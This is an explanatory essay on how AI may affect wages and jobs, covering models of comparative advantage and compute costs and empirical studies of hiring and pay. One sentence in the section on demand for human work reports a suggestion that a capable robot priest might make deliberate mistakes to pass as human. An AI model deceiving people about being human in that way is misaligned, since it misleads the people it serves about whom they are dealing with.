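Suppose a consulting firm's problems each have a technical part and a client part, and the difficulty of one part is unrelated to the difficulty of the other. A consultant can handle the technical part of 60% of problems and the client part of 90%, so she can solve 54% alone. She also has an AI to work with, and on each part, the stronger of the two can handle everything the other can. The AI tries every problem first, and she then uses its help to work on the ones it failed to solve.

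| AI's knowledge (technical, client) | Solved by AI alone | Solved by AI and consultant | Share of AI's failures she turns into successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50% | 40% | 72% | 32 of 60, or 53% |
| 90%, 50% | 45% | 81% | 36 of 55, or 65% |
| 80%, 70% | 56% | 72% | 16 of 44, or 36% |

A consultant's work becomes more valuable when AI improves at the technical part of a job, where it is already ahead of her, because her knowledge of the client can then complete more solutions. If AI instead improves at the client part, where it is behind her, it replaces the contribution that made her useful.

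The performance gap between her and the AI is a bad guide to her wage. In the second row, the AI has come closer to her 54%, yet she is worth more than before. In the third row, the AI has overtaken her, but she can still fix more than a third of its failures.

The example also shows that she should improve her client knowledge rather than her technical knowledge. If she raised her technical knowledge from 60% to 70%, she would do better alone, but the pair would do no better, because the AI already covers 80%. If she raised her client knowledge from 90% to 95%, she could fix 60% of the AI's failures in the first row instead of 53%.

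The table assumes that she and the AI can combine their knowledge perfectly on a single problem. If they can't, she has to solve the problems the AI fails at with her own knowledge alone, and the AI also serves as a screen for which problems reach her. Suppose it fails at 60 problems, of which she can solve 24, or 40%. It then gets better with clients and solves ten more. If eight of the ten were technically beyond her, she can still solve 22 of the remaining 50, or 44%. Her time is worth more because she wastes less of it on problems she can't solve. But if she could have solved six of the ten, her success rate falls to 36%. Because of this screening effect, progress in AI's weak areas no longer has to lower wages in the model.

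The clinical experiments suggest that people often combine their knowledge with AI's badly. The wage rule also works only if someone notices when the AI has failed. It rewards people for fixing the AI's errors, but an employer would have to subtract the right answers they change to wrong ones.

### Would a better AI make the skill less valuable?

People often say that judgment, taste, tacit knowledge and accountability will stay valuable. It helps to ask whether each is scarce because AI lacks it or because people want a person to supply it. If AI lacks it, its value lasts only until AI acquires it. More capable AI has little effect on the value of something people want from a person, though new laws or habits might change it.

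Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully explain, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend in a baby photograph. It used to protect many jobs because programmers could automate only what they could spell out. Autor and Thompson think modern AI has arguably overcome this barrier, since it learns from examples, as people do. An AI can also lack information simply because nobody recorded it, such as what a client tells a consultant over lunch. The consultant keeps this advantage only as long as clients refuse to speak frankly while being recorded, in which case they want a person to talk to.

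Human taste is valuable mostly because AI lacks it for now. Mollick had to supply it when Fable 5.2 built his literature course, but companies can train models on millions of complaints like his. Some buyers will still care who chose the paintings for an exhibition, no matter how well an AI could have chosen them.

Judgment includes skills that AI can acquire, such as knowing which treatment is most likely to shrink a tumour. It also includes decisions that belong to particular people. Whether a few extra months of life are worth the side effects is up to the patient, however good the AI's medical knowledge is, but nobody pays patients for deciding. Similarly, Autor and Thompson point out that someone must decide which problems AI should solve and what values it should serve. In a company, that decision belongs to the owners and the managers they appoint. The owners could make it with an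 AI's advice and no employees, so the need for human decisions is not by itself a reason to expect people to earn wages.

The value of human accountability depends least on what AI can do. A hospital may want a doctor to approve each diagnosis because a doctor can lose her licence, and she could still be required to sign if the AI were far more accurate than she is. But signing takes little work. If a doctor now spends 20 minutes on a case and would need one minute to approve the AI's conclusion, the hospital could handle the same number of cases with a twentieth of the doctors' time. Checking each case properly would take more of their time, but then the hospital would be paying for their ability to find the AI's mistakes, and that ability loses value as the AI makes fewer mistakes.

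## Human wages when AI can do every task

If AI became better than people at every task, firms could still have a reason to employ people. Compute that does one job can't do another at the same time, so a person who takes over a job from AI frees some compute for something else. Her work is worth whatever that compute can then produce.

### What a day of human work saves

Suppose a day of compute can produce either 100 memos or 10 client calls, and a person can do one of either in a day. If she writes a memo, she frees a hundredth of a compute-day, enough for one memo. If she makes a call, she frees a tenth of a compute-day, enough for 10 memos. The firm should therefore put her on calls. AI can make ten times as many calls in a day as she can, but she has the comparative advantage in calls because she gives up only one memo to make one, while the AI gives up ten.

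Suppose a worker makes one call a day and AI can make ten with a compute-day. If a compute-day costs $1,000, each AI call costs $100, so no firm will pay her more than $100 a day. If the price of a compute-day falls to $100, her daily wage can't exceed $10. These are upper limits because employing her has other costs. If her desk and her manager's time cost the firm $20 a day, she could earn at most $80 in the first case, and in the second the firm wouldn't want her even for free.

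A lower dollar wage makes a worker poorer only if the prices of what she buys fall by less than her wage does. If the price of a compute-day falls from $1,000 to $100, the cost of producing a memo falls from $10 to $1, and her maximum wage falls from $100 a day to $10. Either wage buys 10 memos, but her rent won't fall just because memos got cheaper. If housing costs her $40 a day, she can easily pay for it on $100 but not on $10.

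What her wage buys also depends on which tasks AI improves at.

| A compute-day yields | A person's day on calls is worth |
|---|---|
| 100 memos or 10 calls | 10 memos |
| 1,000 memos or 100 calls | 10 memos |
| 1,000 memos or 10 calls | 100 memos |
| 100 memos or 100 calls | 1 memo |

If AI gets ten times better at both tasks, she can buy as many memos as before. If it improves that much only at memos, her calls are worth ten times as many memos. In the last row, AI is 100 times as good as she is at both tasks, so she has no comparative advantage and earns only as many memos as she could have written on her own.

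A firm that owns its data centre faces the same choice as one that rents. Serôdio points out in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that the relevant cost is the opportunity cost of compute, which is the value of its best alternative use. Serôdio also expects firms to keep employees because no contract can cover every situation and the two sides have to trust each other. That could preserve jobs for years, but it wouldn't raise the upper limit on wages.

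Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep good jobs no matter how capable AI becomes, as long as something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would meet this condition, but a shortage of land or energy would not, because people need those too.

Chips are scarce for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 million and 171 million agents on the best models, far fewer than the several billion human workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a wage limit of $100 a day would fall to about $8 a day after one year.

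Employment alone is a poor measure of how workers are doing. In a simulation from *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers kept their jobs but earned lower wages after AI with the skills of an average person entered the market.

### An economy that runs on compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do any valuable work with a finite amount of compute. That includes physical work, since computers can control machines. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

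Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science, and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

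To see how the model works, suppose that every client project takes one memo and one call, so both are bottlenecks, and that there are 1,000 people. Without AI they finish 500 projects a day. AI needs 0.01 compute-days for a memo and 0.1 for a call, or 0.11 for a whole project. Once there are more than ten compute-days available each day, AI writes all the memos and makes some of the calls. Daily output is then

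Y = (Q + 0.1 × 1,000) ÷ 0.11

where Q is the number of compute-days. Each person counts as a tenth of a compute-day, because that is what she saves.

| Compute-days available | Projects per day | Wage, in projects | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 1,818 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 91,818 | 0.91 | 1% |

Output is now linear in compute and labour. An extra compute-day adds about nine projects and an extra person adds 0.91, no matter how much of either there already is. More compute therefore doesn't raise the wage, so people and AI are no longer economic complements. The wage stays at the cost of the compute needed to do a person's work, and the labour share tends to zero.

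Each of Restrepo's results needs somewhat different assumptions.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work | Every task takes a finite amount of compute, and compute grows without limit |
| Output becomes linear in compute and labour | The same, and doubling compute and labour doubles output |
| Wages settle at the cost of the compute that could replace people | The same, with competitive markets and no other technological progress |
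| The labour share tends to zero | The same, with a limited number of people |
| Total wages stay above their level before AGI | Competitive markets, and nothing scarce except compute and people |

The first result is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one side is much larger, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. If all the calls were left to people, 1,000 people could make only 1,000 calls a day, so the economy would never complete more than 1,000 projects a day, however many memos AI wrote.

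People may keep some supplementary work forever, but in this model their wages for it can't keep rising. If a potter's pay rose above the cost of the compute that could replace her, firms would use the compute.

The last result sounds reassuring. Restrepo argues for it by imagining that a few workers move to a zone without AI and produce things as people did before. If they produced more there than they earn outside, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already make output as large as possible, so wages outside must be at least as high as what the workers would produce in the zone.

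However, "before AGI" means an economy with no compute, so the result doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. Suppose compute is abundant and AI can write memos but can't make calls. People make all 1,000 calls, and because nothing else is scarce, each person earns the value of a whole project. If AI then learns to make 10 calls per compute-day, the wage drops from 1 to 0.91. If it learns to make 100, the wage drops to 0.5, which is what people earned without AI.

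The guarantee also fails if land is scarce, because people in the AI-free zone would compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, though that wouldn't help workers who own no land.

Wages can grow in a second version of the model, where AI also does research and better technology makes both compute and people more productive. If compute grows by 20% a year and Restrepo's parameter for how fast ideas get harder to find is 2, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. His equation implies that wages grow by 10% a year, even though the labour share still tends to zero.

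It is hard to say how soon the labour share would fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. At that rate, they would match at most 100,000 brains, a tiny fraction of the human workforce. But Epoch AI's estimate of at least 33 million agents suggests that AI uses far less computation than a brain does for the work it can already do. If the same is true of other work, the labour share could fall much sooner than the comparison with brains implies.

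How wages change on the way to this economy depends on what limits automation. If firms know how to automate a task but lack the compute, total wages rise smoothly. If firms have plenty of compute but AI can't yet do the task, wages can drop suddenly once it can.

### Whether the tasks run out

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh ask whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. They rank tasks by how much compute each one needs and assume that growing computing power lets machines do ever more complex ones. If complexity has a limit, machines can do every task after a finite time, but otherwise people always have something left to do. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

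| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink rapidly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

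Even with an endless supply of tasks, automation crowds people into the ones that remain, so wages keep rising only if capital grows fast enough. With the parameters in these simulations, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. They grow more slowly above that rate and eventually collapse above 18%.

These thresholds seem high because capital in the simulations can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If it could grow by only 4% a year, the same formula would give thresholds of 2% and 4%. Past automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at roughly 2% of the remaining tasks a year, would then already match the rate that is best for wages.

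The complexity of human work may have a limit because the human brain is finite. One objection is that people keep inventing new kinds of work, but Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, was a new task, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham was drawn to the idea of endless complexity but came to doubt that it would protect wages, because high pay for the remaining tasks gives companies a reason to automate them. The speed of automation in the simulations doesn't depend on wages, so the scenarios in which people keep some tasks could be too optimistic.

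A scarce natural resource makes the outlook for wages worse. If minerals receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. A government could keep wages growing by holding back automation, but Korinek and Suh find that the economy would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had.

### When physical work is the limit

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), models a world in which AI takes over thinking much faster than robots take over physical work. It divides work into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that needs a body. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought.

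The intelligence and physical sectors complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. If the amount of physical work is fixed, additional intelligence therefore raises output by less and less, and output cannot rise past a limit. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

As AI takes over thinking, people move into physical jobs. Having more intelligence to combine with their work pushes their wages up, but having more workers compete for the same machines and buildings pushes wages down. With the paper's main parameters, the wage rises if output grows by a larger percentage than the share of workers in physical jobs does. If output grows by 10% and that share goes from 30% to 36%, the wage falls by 13%, but if the share goes only to 31.5%, the wage rises by 8%.

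In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation advances. This is weak evidence that real wages would do the same, because Kording and Marinescu chose two of the parameters to illustrate that pattern. When they give the physical sector more weight, wages rise throughout.

Wages also depend on the amount of AI, which the main simulation holds fixed while AI takes over more tasks. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off, because the number of people and the amount of physical capital are fixed. More investment in machines and buildings would therefore raise wages further.

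The biggest question is how long people will keep the physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu point out that the price of industrial robots took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, while the price of AI for a given task halves roughly every six months. But a robot's usefulness also depends on the AI that controls it, which is quickly getting cheaper. If robots learn to do all physical work, Restrepo's model describes the resulting economy, and the Brookings model describes only the transition.

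### The horse comparison

Engines made most working horses redundant. People who expect AI to do the same to human workers can put their argument like this:

1. An owner keeps a working horse only if its work is worth more than its upkeep.
2. Engines became so cheap that most horses' work was worth less than their feed and stabling, even though horses must have had a comparative advantage in something.
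3. Horses therefore lost their jobs, and their numbers collapsed.
4. AI could reduce the value of human work in the same way.
5. People have upkeep too, since they need food and shelter.
6. Human wages could therefore fall below what it costs to stay alive.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) mainly rejects the fourth step. He argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were better by about the same factor at everything horses did. The gap between human and AI abilities varies much more from task to task. Even workers with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of just under 2, though they are far more alike than humans and AI are.

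In the memo example, uneven AI abilities do raise a person's wage, to 10 memos a day from the one they would earn if AI were equally far ahead at both tasks. But even if people and AI aren't perfect substitutes, the horse argument still applies if the value of a person's work falls below the cost of their upkeep, and 10 memos may not pay for food. Horses weren't perfect substitutes for engines either, since they could find their own food and reproduce, but engines still replaced them.

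Supply is also a problem for wages, because it takes about 20 years to raise and train a new worker, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI system in minutes. Whenever people earn more than it costs to run AI that does the same work, companies have a reason to add more AI.

A better reply, from Tabarrok, is that technology and capital will make people more productive. Unlike horses, which couldn't drive tractors, people can use new tools. AI will be able to use them too, but wages can still rise, as they do in the version of Restrepo's model where AI does research.

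Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that technology may keep wages up for many years but doubts that it can do so forever, because progress has physical limits. If productivity grew by even 1% a year, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down as the number of AI workers grows.

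Suppose, in his model, that land receives 5% of income, and that capital and the combined workforce of people and AI both grow a thousandfold while technology does not change. The wage would fall by only 29% measured in goods in general, but the amount of land that a day's wage can rent would fall by 99.9%, because AI companies would be bidding for the same land. If food still took as much land to grow, people who live on wages alone would starve.

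Barnett's own guess is that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The model can't produce such numbers without a forecast of how fast technology will improve. He also stresses that low wages needn't mean poverty, because people can have income from investments or the state.

### Work that people want from people

Tabarrok's last reply is that people will own the AI and spend much of their new income on things other people do. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It consists of goods and services that are worth more because a human provided them, such as therapy, teaching, hospitality or a handmade suit.

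If buyers care who does the work, Restrepo's limit on wages no longer applies, because no amount of compute can turn a machine into a human. Restrepo doubts they would care that much, and imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Surely few parents would. But someone who wants friends at a wedding wouldn't accept machines that behave like friends.

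Imas offers evidence that this demand grows as people get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education. But people do most of this work today partly because machines can't, so the figures don't show what rich households would choose if a robot could teach or serve them just as well for a hundredth of the price.

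His experiments, in which people bid for art prints, are more relevant. Being a print's only owner raised its value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had been involved. This suggests that AI makes things feel less exclusive. The experiments didn't measure how much more people would pay for human work in general, and art is probably one of the most favourable cases for human work.

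A rough calculation shows how much demand for human work would keep total wages from falling. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays $60 of it in wages. AI then raises output to $1,000 and takes over everything except work that people specifically want humans to do. If people spend 10% of all income on that work, total wages rise to $100, although the labour share falls from 60% to 10%. If they spend 5%, total wages fall to $50. At 6%, total wages stay at $60.

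The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wonders whether services that people do for each other can be a big part of an economy in which machines do everything else. Much of that economy might consist of machines building more machines. If only a quarter of every $1,000 of output goes to consumption, and 10% of that consumption is spent on human services, wages come to just $25. Imas expects the labour share to stay substantial, though he doesn't claim that it won't fall. For it to stay substantial, human services must keep a large share of all spending, including investment, as output grows.

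This demand fits the definition of economic complementarity, even though AI doesn't help with the work itself. A pianist who gives the same concert as before gets no uplift from AI and has no team synergy with it. But AI has made her audience richer, so they pay more for a ticket, and the market value of an extra concert rises. AI and her work are therefore complements in what people want to buy. Her income then depends on who receives the gains from AI and whether those people like concerts.

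Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, also predicts rising pay for similar jobs, but for a different reason. He argues that AI can't learn some skills, such as noticing that a student has stopped listening, because people learn them by living through situations that no training data records. That would be ordinary complementarity in production, and it would end if AI learned the same skills from video or its own conversations with students.

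A preference for human work can also fail to support wages if buyers can't tell whether a person did it. Korinek and Suh suggest that a sufficiently capable robot priest might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for systems that prove a person did the work. Such proof would protect a pianist from machines passing as human, but she would still have to compete with people who had lost their other jobs.

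## What labour markets show so far

AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work. The clearest change so far is that young people find it harder to get hired for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this change is due to AI. They can't settle the question by measuring how much AI helps people, because firms may employ more or fewer people when each worker gets more done.

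### When a report takes half the work

Suppose consulting firms together sell 100 reports a month. Each report takes 40 hours, and AI cuts that to 20. If the price also halves, total hours depend on how many more reports clients buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, and total hours change by a factor of

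½ × 2^ε

| Price elasticity of demand | Reports sold if the price halves | Hours of work if the price halves | Hours of work if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71% of before | 58% of before |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 67% |
| 2 | 400 | 200% | 89% |

AI uplift is 2 in every row because each person writes twice as many reports per hour. In the last column, the firms keep part of the saving as profit or spend it on compute, and hours fall even when clients are quite sensitive to price.

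A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because a firm that cuts its prices also wins clients from rivals. If ε is 2 for one firm and 0.5 for the industry, the first firm to adopt AI doubles its hours, but the industry's total hours fall by 29% once every firm has adopted it. A study that compares firms with and without AI could therefore find that adopters are adding jobs while the industry as a whole is losing them.

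### Companies that adopt AI

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It inferred that a company had adopted AI if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI.

Their model splits the change in a firm's demand for each type of worker into two parts. The first, the productivity effect, is the same throughout the firm. If AI lowers costs and the firm sells more, it needs more workers of every type. The second is a change in what each type of worker does, which can differ between groups. AI might take over much of a junior analyst's work while giving a senior analyst more drafts to direct and check.

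Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) estimates that over five years, senior employment at AI-adopting companies rose by 6.7%, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points.

These figures would fit a company that began with 285 juniors and 715 seniors and ended with about 276 juniors and 763 seniors, a 4% increase in total employees. If it had added the seniors and kept all its juniors, the junior share would still have fallen by 1.3 points, so about two thirds of the shift comes from senior hiring. This reconstruction is rough, but it is consistent with Chandar and Klein Teeselink's conclusion that the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew.

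The same head counts can show how differently changes in tasks affected demand for seniors and juniors, but not how large the productivity effect was. In a simple version of the model where the two effects add up, a productivity effect of 4% would mean that changes in tasks raised demand for seniors by 2.7% and lowered demand for juniors by 7%. A productivity effect of 1% would mean a 5.7% rise for seniors and a 4% fall for juniors. The gap between the two groups is 9.7 points in both cases. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call their evidence for a modest productivity gain suggestive.

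Senior workers in exposed occupations, where AI could do or speed up many tasks, seem to gain the most. At companies that adopted AI, employment in computing and mathematical roles, which are among the most exposed, rose by 0.8 percentage points, again with a shift towards senior staff. Junior losses were somewhat larger in richer and more digitised countries. The growing demand for experienced people in exposed jobs is consistent with AI complementing their work.

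The main difficulty is that a company may adopt AI because it is already growing. To reduce this problem, Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. A multinational's decision to adopt AI is less likely to reflect how well any one foreign affiliate is doing. The comparison can't show whether adopters grew by taking business from rivals. It also misses companies that use AI without mentioning it in job advertisements.

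*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, found that total employment at firms that adopted AI fell behind its earlier trend. The study linked an official survey of firms' technology to a register of every wage payment in the country, and compared each firm that first used AI in 2023 with its own earlier employment trend. After two years, adopters had fallen behind their trend by 6% more than non-adopters had, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. Adopters hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off. Their employment in occupations exposed to AI ended up 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

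Firm size could explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Danish shortfall comes entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, and companies with foreign affiliates are usually much larger. Large companies may also find it easier to sell the extra output. The method matters too, because a firm that happened to be growing unusually fast before 2023 would probably have fallen behind its own trend even without AI.

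Even within Denmark, studies disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found no relationship between changes in a firm's employment and whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. But encouragement is a different measure from first use, because many people use AI at work without being told to and some ignore the encouragement.

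In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They classed a firm as having adopted generative AI if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator". Junior employment fell sharply at these firms compared with others, while senior employment hardly changed.

Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that AI can lower demand for juniors both by taking over their tasks and by making them more productive. Lower demand for juniors is therefore consistent with the customer support study, in which AI helped novices most. If novices resolve 34% more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, the firm needs about a quarter fewer novice hours.

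### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

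Firms have reduced the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them, rather than by dismissing those they had. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. ProMarket reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where hires of 22- to 25-year-olds at highly exposed employers fell by a large amount and departures changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish employers generally have to lay off their newest employees first, which limits whom they can dismiss.

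Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found the same pattern among people looking for work. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among young people, because people are taking longer to find jobs rather than losing them faster.

Whether AI caused all this is much less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and test several other explanations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records since 2018.

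| What the comparison adjusts for | Most exposed minus least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data are compatible both with no effect of AI and with an effect as large as the unadjusted gap.

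The education result is hard to interpret because graduates tend to work in exposed occupations. Without adjusting for education, a fall in demand for graduates that is unrelated to AI would look like an effect of AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of work graduates do, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to a weak market for graduates.

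The timing also raises doubts about whether AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. In Cerina, Nobili and Rosso's *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (2026), junior postings in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones, but this gap also opened in 2021–22, and its trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. In a simple before-and-after comparison, part of the gap would look like an effect of ChatGPT, but differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work account for that part.

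Interest rates seem the weaker of these two explanations. Adjusting for them barely changes the payroll results, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is harder to rule out. It explains little of the gap in the payroll data, but those data compare young people in different occupations. Cerina and colleagues instead compare junior and senior postings. Postings can also mislead, since employers may advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

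Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging during the pandemic, but point out that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. So AI probably accounts for some of the fall in entry-level hiring, but the 19% shortfall is better read as the total change to be explained than as AI's effect.

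### Why national figures barely move

Studies of the whole workforce find little evidence that AI has affected jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 14, 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment. The Lab's earlier *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was common at work.

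This is compatible with a large effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If AI had caused the entire 21-point difference in growth, and none of these people had found other work, total employment would be lower by

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 1.2%

at most. An ordinary change in the economy could easily hide that. In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

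Official data show a small difference of the same kind. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations that the US government considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment grew by 0.8%. These occupations have about 10 million jobs, and would have had about 100,000 more if they had grown at the overall rate.

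*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI is closing off entry-level work. The study compared them with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

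Fairlie and Wu's result and the payroll findings can both be true if, for example, some graduates who fail to get programming jobs work in restaurants instead. These graduates aren't counted among young people in exposed jobs, but they aren't unemployed. They may well earn less, and they aren't getting the experience that would make them senior programmers. The result is therefore evidence against mass unemployment among graduates, but only weak evidence about whether they are getting the jobs they trained for.

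The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) makes a stronger case against AI as the main cause of young people's troubles in the job market. Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers with and without degrees, although those without are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Something other than AI must be affecting at least those without degrees.

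It may also be too early for large effects. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives that ended in January 2026. It found that 69% of businesses in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia used AI, but that AI had had little effect on employment or productivity. A firm counts as a user even if only a few employees occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

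*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a nationally representative survey of American workers to measure which tasks they use AI for. Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. AI exposure scores explain only part of the variation in use. Studies that rely on these scores therefore count many workers who don't use AI as affected by it, which could make a real effect harder to find.

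### Whether AI is holding down pay

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, links AI to weaker wage growth. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring each occupation's exposure to AI from records of what people ask Claude. They used difference-in-differences, which tests whether the wage gap between exposed and other occupations changed after AI arrived. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in the rest. They found no detectable effect on employment.

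One paper concludes that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. It estimates that this costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. A few unusual occupations could therefore produce the whole result. The paper's larger estimates, such as a 24.3% decline for service workers, must be based on even fewer occupations.

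Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute adds that the gap can widen without anyone losing pay. If AI makes software cheaper, businesses may spend the savings on other things and raise demand for other workers. If programmers' wages stayed flat and everyone else's rose by 3% as a result, the method would show a 3-point loss for programmers. Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, and the correction would have lowered pay in exposed jobs even without AI.

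The Apollo result contradicts the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms adjusted employment and not base pay, and Bonin and colleagues also find no change in Danish wages. Edlich and Slok find that pay changed and employment did not. This may be partly because Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, where a fall in employment among the youngest workers hardly shows.

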